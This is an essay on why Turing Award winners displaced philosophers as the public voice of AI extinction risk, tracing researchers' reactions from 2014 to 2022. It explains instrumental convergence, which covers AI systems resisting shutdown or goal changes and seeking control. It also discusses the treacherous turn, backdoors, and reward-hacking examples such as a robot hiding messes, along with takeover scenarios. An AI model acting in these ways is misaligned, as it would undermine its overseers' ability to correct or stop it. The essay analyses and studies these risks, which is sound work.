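# How Turing Award winners replaced philosophers as the public face of AI risk

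## What changed after 2023, and two explanations for it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Until about 2022, people who had heard of the idea mostly connected it with philosophers, above all Nick Bostrom of Oxford University, and most machine learning researchers disregarded it. From May 2023, the best-known people warning about it were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who had spent their careers on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who rejects the warning.

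In 2015 a typical public speaker on the subject was Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. That year he gave a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* According to Amara's transcript, he began by conceding that some people find his topic "science fiction-y, far out there, crazy". He told the audience that AI was still nowhere near the human ability to learn and plan across different fields. He was asking them to be concerned about a machine that did not yet exist and that he thought might be decades away. He and his colleagues had asked leading AI experts for the year by which there was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group.

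By mid-2023 the typical speaker on AI risk had helped to build the technology. Hinton, then 75, left Google that May so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). Much of what he said that week was about fake images, lost jobs and "bad actors", and loss of control was one worry among several. *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (Associated Press, 2023) noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all raised alarms about AI, but that the concerns of insiders in AI research were "attracting particular attention". On 30 May Hinton and his fellow laureate Yoshua Bengio signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but LeCun did not (IT Brew, 2023). Three weeks later Mannie (2023) reported for the Canadian broadcaster Global News that two of AI's "godfathers"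 thought it might wipe out humanity.

### The warning in outline

In this warning, intelligence means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of this skill can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have a goal that people would find worthwhile. The trouble comes from goals that its makers specify badly. In the TED talk he imagined a system whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is far more capable than people, it can pursue its goal more effectively by taking control of the world and putting electrodes into everyone's facial muscles. Another system turns the planet into a giant computer to solve a hard mathematical problem. Bostrom called these "cartoon examples". His general point was that a definition of the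 goal has to include everything people care about, because a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever is left out.

Instrumental convergence, the step that turns an odd goal into a dangerous one, is the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources, self-preservation and control, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent designed with no desire to survive has a reason to avoid shutdown if its goal lies in the future, because it is more likely to reach that goal if it is still there to act. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goals, since an agent with different goals next year will not work for the present ones. People can switch the system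 off or rewrite its goals, which makes them obstacles, and they would lose control because a system that plans better than they do could see those moves coming. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist.

Bostrom answered the objection that people could simply turn the machine off by saying that they might depend on it by then, as they depend on the internet. He added that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to stop humans and never managed it. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could build a system that learns what people value, provided they worked out how before anyone built a superintelligence. Philosophers still argue about how much of the instrumental convergence thesis is true. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found a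 bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. These findings support part of the thesis, but far from all of it.

Bengio gave much the same warning in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which he wrote as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims, with counterarguments and replies. He argued that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle reach human-level intelligence. It would then surpass people, because it could copy itself across many computers and pool what the copies learn. If it pursued goals that did not strictly include the well-being of humanity, it could do catastrophic harm. One of his examples, a system that takes over most of the planet as computing infrastructure, is almost the same as Bostrom's mathematical machine. Bengio also described a danger that the TED talk leaves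 out, a person who wants to destroy humanity and builds a rogue system on purpose. A larger difference was that Bengio thought superintelligence was "closer than most people expected just a year ago", although he also wrote that the language models of the time had little or no agency. Between 2015 and 2023, the speaker and the technology had changed, but the core of the argument had stayed much the same.

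### The prize and the people

The Association for Computing Machinery has given the Turing Award since 1966 for "major contributions of lasting importance to computing", according to the US National Science Foundation's page *Turing Awardees*. Google funds the $1 million prize. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won it for their work on deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many layers of simple units. Most computer scientists had once dismissed the approach. In the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton described the prize as "sort of an acceptance by the computer science community that this stuff isn't crazy". Bostrom had used the same word about his own subject. The award honours the three men's work and persistence, and has no bearing on their forecasts of where AI would lead.

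Before 2022 the people who warned the public about AI came mostly from outside machine learning. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument famous. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, counted AI among the gravest threats to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky is often grouped with these philosophers, but he is a self-taught writer, not an academic philosopher. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, on which monsters carry off women in torn dresses because the artist found such women attractive and never asked whether a giant insect would. On this view, people make the same mistake when they expect a machine to have human motives.

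LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, but the three are old friends who share a prize and a scientific outlook. Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and worked mainly at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with an error rate not much more than half the runner-up's, and Google bought their company the next year. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, introduced a technique called attention to machine translation, which led to the design behind current chatbots. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, built networks that read handwriting at Bell Labs, and became head of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. From 2004 the three met regularly in a Canadian research programme that Hinton had set up.

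### Four measures of uptake

Uptake is how far researchers accept the warning, and a researcher can accept it in some respects but not others. Familiarity is whether she knows the argument, for instance whether she could explain instrumental convergence. Private belief is how likely she thinks the outcome is. Public endorsement is what she says or signs under her own name. Choice of work is whether she shifts her own research to the problem.

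A researcher who designs software to read medical scans might say on an anonymous questionnaire that there is a 10% chance advanced AI ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control. Her estimate comes from conversations over lunch, and she has never heard of instrumental convergence. She says nothing in public, partly because she supposes that few of her colleagues agree, and she does the same work as she did five years ago. A poll would count her among the worried, but a list of signatories or a count of AI safety papers would miss her. If Hinton then spoke out and a petition went round her department, she might sign it while still believing the chance is 10% and still working on scans. Someone who saw only the signatures would conclude that Hinton had changed her mind, when he had only made her willing to say publicly what she already believed.

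In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, though until recently he had expected 20 to 50. That month Bengio signed an open letter asking for a halt to the development of more advanced systems, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Experts can also be concerned about AI risk without being familiar with its basic concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

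### The messenger, the machines, or both

The messenger explanation is that researchers resisted the warning because philosophers and other outsiders delivered it, and listened once respected colleagues did. It implies that if Hinton and Bengio had said in 2015 what they said in 2023, much of the field would have listened, even though the best systems were far weaker then. Deference is one way this could work. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum essay, describes a friend of the writer who was unconvinced by the usual arguments for AI safety until he heard Hinton that May. The writer thought the friend had changed his mind too much on one man's word. Deference changes private belief, but a colleague's example can also make it safe to voice a belief that someone already holds, as with the scan researcher, and then only public endorsement changes.

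The capability explanation is that researchers listened because AI systems improved faster than they had expected. If it is right, the field would have started to listen to Bostrom after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even if the laureates had kept quiet. The improvement had to be unexpected, because a system that does roughly what researchers forecast gives them no reason to revise their views, however impressive it looks to everyone else. A researcher may accept every step of the argument for AI risk and still set it aside because she thinks human-level machines are fifty years off. If her forecast drops to fifteen years, she loses her reason for ignoring the warning, even though she has heard no new argument.

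The two explanations may also combine, with better systems convincing the laureates and the laureates then convincing colleagues. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass humans. If the mixed explanation is right, colleagues who used ChatGPT in the same months should have kept roughly the same views until the laureates spoke. The early writers would also have had an indirect influence, since Bengio appealed to more than two decades of AI safety work when he argued that it is hard to give a machine the goals its makers intend.

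| | Messenger explanation | Capability explanation | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do views move? | After respected colleagues speak out | After systems outrun forecasts, even if no famous researcher has spoken | The laureates' views after a surprising system, other researchers' after the laureates speak |
| Whose views move? | Those of people who look up to the new speakers | Those of people whose forecasts proved too slow, whomever they admire | The laureates' first, then those of researchers who trust them |
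| Did non-philosophers fail earlier? | No, if the field respected them | Yes, because the systems were still weak | Yes, because weak systems left the most respected researchers unconvinced |
| Do philosophers gain a hearing later? | No, they are still outsiders | Yes, because the same evidence now supports them | Only a little, and mostly through the laureates |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was already warning publicly about loss of control before Bostrom's TED talk. If machine learning researchers ignored him too, the messenger explanation looks weaker. Its defenders could reply that specialists in neural networks never regarded him as one of their own, which is fair as long as they decide beforehand who counts as a respected colleague. If they count only people who turned out to be persuasive, no evidence could count against the explanation.

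LeCun is a problem for both explanations. He watched the same systems improve as Hinton and Bengio did and was not persuaded, so surprise at the systems cannot explain the change by itself. He also holds the same prize, so an appeal to respected colleagues has to account for why some researchers followed Hinton rather than LeCun. In August 2023, Bengio wondered in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how rational colleagues who share humanist values could disagree so strongly.

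The timing of events doesn't help much in separating the two explanations either. Only about six months passed between the release of ChatGPT and Hinton's departure from Google, so a survey of researchers taken before the first and repeated only after the second would have captured the effects of both. The years before 2022 allow a cleaner comparison, because the systems were still weak and other computer scientists besides Russell were making the argument.

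## 2014 to 2016: how machine learning researchers received Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a best-seller. His central fear was an intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, put forward in the 1960s. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than people could design a still better machine, and so on until machines far surpassed people. Bostrom argued that making such a machine do what people want, which he called the control problem, might take longer than building it. If so, researchers would need to start working on control long before they knew how to build the machine.

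Bostrom also did not expect much warning. Khatchadourian (2015) reported his reasoning in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile. Researchers might work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and then match a genius almost at once, because the two human brains are nearly identical. Slow early progress would therefore be a poor guide to the speed of the last step.

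Bostrom's book lacked what a typical machine learning paper presented, which was a method and its score on a shared test. It opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to steal an owl's egg and raise the owl as their protector, and who put off the question of how to tame an owl until they have one. Elsewhere, Bostrom asks what would follow if people knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. He discusses real programs only as illustrations. One of them, Eurisko, taught itself a naval war game in 1981 and won a national tournament by fielding thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. Its opponents insisted on new rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. The example shows how a program can reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted, but it was more than thirty years old. Bostrom also writes that many of the book's points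 are "probably wrong", and admits in an endnote that he does not know which.

### What researchers objected to

David Krueger saw the reception from inside one of the leading deep learning laboratories. He had gone into AI largely because he feared it could cause human extinction, and in 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He thought his new colleagues might have good reasons for not worrying, but he found most had not considered the question. Once, over drinks, somebody asked what would follow superhuman AI. Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

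Krueger recalls that after *Superintelligence* appeared, researchers often dismissed it as "philosophy", as though that refuted it, and resented what they saw as ignorant speculation. By his account, they also began to discuss the subject because the publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves. He published these recollections more than ten years later, having argued with his colleagues throughout. They are better evidence of the mood around him than of how many researchers objected to philosophy as such.

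Researchers who complained about outsiders at the time usually gave a reason. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Popular Science, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood complexity and scaling "a little better" than newcomers. He meant that extra computing power often helps very little. For some hard problems, the known methods may need twice as many steps for each variable added, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables. Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Michael Littman of Brown University used similar limits to argue against "runaway intelligence" and called the idea of machines enslaving or destroying humanity "purely science fiction". The limits are real, and they make a sudden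 explosion in intelligence less likely. They weaken the rest of the warning less, because people cannot solve such problems exactly either, and a machine would only have to do better than people.

The most common objection was that the danger was too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had mocked the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex", but he was more careful in conversation, agreeing with Bostrom that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions. He had explored them himself in a short paper decades earlier and decided that they were too remote to think about productively. He thought much of the disagreement came from the different time scales people had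 in mind.

Andrew Ng gave this view its best-known form. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an early 2015 interview, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He explained that Mars might be colonised and overpopulated in some hundreds of years, but nobody could usefully work on that problem now. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said this was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

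By March 2016 Ng had a shorter version for a conference in San Francisco: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). This version makes the danger sound absurd, while the longer one claims only that the danger is remote and that there is no research to do on it yet.

Even if superintelligence was far off, it did not follow that work on its risks could wait. Bostrom argued that a distant problem needs early work if it takes a long time to solve, and some of that work could already be done. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter with a list of research problems. One was how to design a system that does not try to avoid being switched off or given a new purpose, which a mathematician could start on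 without having a superintelligence to study. Timing also did not separate the researchers who shared Bostrom's concern from those who did not. Etzioni polled fellows of the main professional association for AI researchers for MIT Technology Review (2016). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 92.5 percent of the 80 who replied said that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Stuart Russell, who shared Bostrom's concern, was among those who answered "more than 25 years".

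Some researchers objected that the warning would harm their field. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (Popular Science, March 2015), Bengio said the worry in his field was "the fear-mongering". He said it could confuse the public and put off investors and students, and that "crazy people" might target researchers. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, and older researchers remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier promises failed. These would be reasons not to spread the warning even if it were true. They would apply more strongly to an eminent AI researcher, whose alarm would frighten investors more than a philosopher's.

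Etzioni also objected to the mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian view is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a system might be extremely capable without pursuing goals of its own, and instrumental convergence applies only to systems that pursue goals. Bostrom had considered such a machine, an "oracle" that only answers yes or no, but doubted it would be safe, because finding the answer might itself involve goal-directed steps. An oracle asked whether a DeLorean can become a time machine might obtain a car to test the idea. Nobody could settle the dispute by experiment in 2015, since the best systems then labelled photographs and played Atari games.

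Only the objection about outsiders concerns who is making the argument. Better AI systems could weaken the objections about distance and the lack of research to do, no matter who pointed to those systems. They could also weaken Etzioni's objection, but only if they acted with some independence.

### Whether philosophers were the public face

Like much of the coverage, the article that carried Ng's remark about Mars contrasted his views with those of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and did not mention Bostrom. Popular Science called Musk and Hawking "the collective voice of AI panic" and complained that reporters kept quoting the same two people, neither of whom was an AI researcher. When Bill Gates expressed concern a few weeks later, the magazine welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" in *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The writer of the Marginal Revolution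 post openly objects to the messengers, and begins by noting that, as far as he knows, none of the three men had worked substantially on AI.

Physicists had also spoken about AI risk before the book came out. On 1 May 2014, according to a University of Nottingham blog, Hawking, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth author warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) argues that prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs with questionable knowledge of AI played the leading role in making it look like an existential threat between 2014 and 2018.

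Bostrom supplied much of the argument that Musk, Gates and Hawking carried to a larger audience. Musk promoted the book on Twitter and Gates recommended it. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* attributed the media excitement to Musk, Hawking and the book. Researchers who wanted to refute the argument also turned to Bostrom's work. Etzioni's poll, for example, used his definition of superintelligence. Philosophers were the intellectual source of the warning. Contrary to the usual account, though, the public heard it at least as often in these years from Hawking, Musk and Gates.

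AI researchers may have discounted the warning because of who delivered it, since the complaint that Bostrom was not an AI researcher also applied to Musk. But a lack of fame or general scientific standing cannot have been the problem, because AI researchers also discounted Hawking, who was probably the most famous scientist alive.

### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun said

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke. Bostrom complained from the stage that people either think controlling AI is probably hopeless or think the problem will solve itself, and that neither camp sees any need for effort now. Khatchadourian later found the two men talking. Hinton did not expect human-level AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton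 replied that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because she is biologically wired for it, he said, but less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

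Krueger remembers all three future laureates as playing down the danger, which is only half right about Hinton. Hinton did think the danger was distant, and his date was two decades later than the median in Bostrom's own poll of researchers. But he took the danger itself seriously, and his example of a child and its parents makes much the same point as Bostrom's example of chimpanzees and humans. A few sentences at the end of a conference are limited evidence, especially as a colleague called everyone to drinks before Hinton could elaborate. Still, if he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, a shorter forecast would have been enough to alarm him, without a new argument or a more respectable person to make it.

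Bengio was more dismissive at first. Krueger recalls him saying that people "read too much science fiction" and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. Bengio played down the concerns on Radio Canada, then sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article, apparently the January piece in Popular Science, that criticized the Future of Life Institute's letter. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

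In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, a January 2016 interview with Knight (2016), Bengio said that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. He said that rapid self-improvement was "not how AI is built these days", since machines learn slowly from millions of examples and their gains are narrow. Still, when Knight asked whether it was important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, he said "Absolutely". He worried more about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising, and about lost jobs.

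A comment in a forum discussion of the interview *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory who had talked to him several times and thought that he "has moved on this issue". Krueger later gave a similar account, in which Bengio went from treating the concern as nonsense to thinking it valid and worth a few people's time, though far from urgent. A student with no reputation seems to have contributed to that change, which does not fit the messenger explanation well. Advances in AI may have contributed too. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that computers would not be able to describe the content of an image for at least twenty years, and a month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs.

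LeCun was the most consistent sceptic. He told Popular Science that human-level AI was a difficult, if not hopeless, goal. In a half-joking Facebook post, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away. He wrote that it would take many "stupid engineering mistakes" at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He added that a general AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent" to take over the world, and that if anyone built such an AI, engineers could build a specialised one to destroy it.

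Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that he and Bostrom also expected the danger to be decades away. He added that the concern was harm as a side effect, and that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's argument that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For instance, a program that heats an office might count only the temperature and the fuel bill, and shut every vent because fresh air lets heat escape. LeCun's car analogy has some force here, because a competent engineer would notice the stale air and add air quality to the objective. The real difference between LeCun and Bostrom was over whether engineers could notice every such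 omission in a far more capable system and correct it in time.

The three still signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. A 2015 blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, lists them and Etzioni among the signatories. The letter followed a private meeting of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico and called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Selman, who had contributed to it, said it was meant to calm the press and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Signing the letter in 2015 therefore did not mean publicly endorsing the warning about extinction.

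### Stuart Russell as a test

If Bostrom's problem was his lack of standing in AI, Russell should have had a better reception, since he had co-written the standard AI textbook and had been speaking about loss of control since a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. To challenge his colleagues' confidence about when advanced AI would arrive, he told them a story from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read the remark, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

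Krueger hoped that Russell's support would end the claim that no serious person was worried. Instead, he recalls, the deep learning researchers around him wrote Russell off as "GOFAI", short for good old-fashioned AI, the tradition that built systems from logic and hand-written rules. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos likewise treats symbolic AI and neural networks as separate domains of expertise. Researchers who had just seen neural networks outperform the older methods may even have taken Russell's famous textbook as a sign that his ideas had lost out.

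Russell and Allan Dafoe, a researcher associated with Bostrom's institute, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that he had not addressed the book's argument. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they also criticised the design of his survey, and he responded constructively and apologised. This exchange seems unlikely to have happened if Bostrom's side had consisted only of philosophers, though an apology over a survey did not amount to agreement about the danger.

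An earlier episode suggests that insiders could fail to persuade even their own professional association to take the subject seriously. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who became the association's president-elect in 2007, convened a meeting at Asilomar in California while Bostrom was still working on his book, and one group there studied long-term risks. Most participants were sceptical about the intelligence explosion and concluded that near-term concerns deserved more attention. Selman remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Some panellists suspected that transhumanists, enthusiasts for radically enhancing human beings, had created the sense of urgency, so outsiders affected even this discussion. But the organisers were respected AI researchers, and their colleagues mainly doubted that superintelligent machines would come any time soon.

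By 2016 researchers mostly responded with politeness instead of mockery. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own research. More of them now knew the argument, but few seemed to think it was relevant to their work. It is unclear from Russell's case whether a better-placed speaker would have changed that, because deep learning researchers had a reason to discount him and he was speaking when human-level AI still seemed decades away, even to him. A fairer test would be someone from deep learning giving the same warning while the systems were still weak.

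## 2016 to 2022: the same arguments from machine learning researchers

The closest thing to such a test came in June 2016, when six researchers, most of whom worked on neural networks, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote it with colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Nobody could dismiss them as philosophers or as veterans of an older kind of AI. But they did not repeat Bostrom's warning. In the introduction, they mentioned superintelligent machines only to argue that researchers could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative.

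They wrote about accidents in the machine learning of the time. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results", as quoted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They drew on about 170 papers, sorted the problems into five types, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or cover up a mess because it earns its reward when it sees no mess. It might need more guidance than people have time to give. It might explore by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory where they are dangerous.

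### Breaking vases in a simulation

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. Going straight through a vase takes three seconds and scores 7, while going round it takes five seconds and scores 5. A robot that learns to maximise its score will break the vase, because the designer didn't include the vase in the score. This illustrates Bostrom's and Russell's point about whatever an objective leaves out, with an example simple enough to run on a student's computer.

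The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the room. Amodei and his colleagues suggested a general penalty on impact instead. The robot would maximise *R* − *λd*, where *R* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the room has moved from some reference state, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The reference state is hard to choose. If it is the room as it was at the start, the robot also loses points when people move things, so it could score higher by stopping them. A better reference is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still.

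They also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would avoid situations where it could do great damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. This comes close to treating instrumental convergence as a quantity that a programmer can reduce. The obvious measure of influence is flawed because it counts how many different outcomes the robot can bring about, regardless of how large their effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

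"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in a simple simulated world with a fixed goal, such as moving a block, and obstacles, such as vases, that change place every time. Researchers would test whether a robot with an impact penalty learns to avoid the vases without being told to. A graduate student could have run this experiment in 2016, which answered Andrew Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. The paper took no position on the objection that human-level machines were far off.

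Krueger credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, together with the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference, with giving the problem some legitimacy. The paper's list of problems became a standard reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* calls it "commonly cited" but also examines what it misses in real accidents. By Krueger's account, though, most of the field still sided with Ng or Bengio, and a growing number of researchers saw talk of extinction as a distraction.

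### The field-builders' diagnosis

By the early 2020s, several self-described field-builders, who try to draw researchers into AI safety, blamed the way the subject had been presented. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2022, first posted in 2021) with Nicholas Carlini and with John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper. It set out four areas ready for research: withstanding hazards, identifying them, reducing those inside the model, and reducing those in the wider system around it.

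Hendrycks explained the strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He wanted over a third of the machine learning community to work on safety, and planned to win people over with "interesting problems" and prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments". He and his co-authors avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because he thought research devoted only to AGI was a "nonstarter" for most academics. They left extinction implicit or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead.

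He then gave the reasons they had kept out of the paper. A researcher might study backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, as a problem in computer security. Hendrycks thought this work also helped prevent a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a system behaving well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. He also thought that earlier safety research relied too much on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, as the robot with the vase does. Most machine learning researchers worked on other things, such as text and images.

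In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, developed the approach in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They complained that older safety research relied on mathematics and theory to study "strictly futuristic risks". They wanted safety researchers to work as machine learning researchers do, breaking a distant goal into small problems, measuring progress and having to convince anonymous reviewers. They wrote in the fifth post that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems* "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Hendrycks himself had been strongly moved in high school by a work of moral philosophy, Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, and had chosen AI on the advice that it was a way to reduce existential risk. He evidently doubted that moral philosophy and existential risk would draw in thousands of others.

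Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, reached similar conclusions from between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, at talks, in his laboratory and beside a poster inviting questions on AI safety. He described them in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). Most people were more open than he had expected. They took him less seriously if he began with extinction, and more seriously if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to be impressed by papers, even before peer review, but not by blog posts. He recommended sending them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* first.

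Hobbhahn did discuss extinction. He says that many conversations reached the subject after half an hour, and that people responded better to "there are plausible arguments" than to "we're all gonna die". Most of the people he spoke to found deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than a machine causing harm because its goal was badly specified.

The community around the argument also made academics wary. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Krueger as saying that until quite recently most academics wrote off the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you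 to their religion". Krueger also wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers took the forum's confident claims about future AI as a sign of ignorance.

The neglect was mutual. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Some machine learning researchers may have ignored the warning because nobody had presented it in a venue they read. Neither the messenger explanation nor the capability explanation accounts for this possibility.

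Field-builders claimed that researchers distrusted philosophers and rationalists, and that they disliked speculation and talk of extinction. Only the first claim supports the explanation that the messenger mattered. If the content was the problem, Hinton would have met the same resistance had he used the same words.

### A reading test with 28 researchers

Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closest to testing this directly. In a pilot study, they asked randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI risk. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates (2022) reported the study on 28 December in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*

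Steinhardt, Schulman and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, each wrote one of the texts. Christiano had since specialised in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Russell wrote the fourth text, and Sam Bowman, who works on language processing, wrote the fifth. The sixth was a talk by Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. According to Stanford's *Vael Gates*, Gates's doctorate was in neuroscience, so the talk was by neither a philosopher nor a machine learning researcher. The last two texts were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, an analyst and a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

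The table lists the texts in overall order of preference, with tied places shown as a range. The study did not rank Christiano's talk on agreement.

| Author | Text | Liked | Agreed with | Found informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
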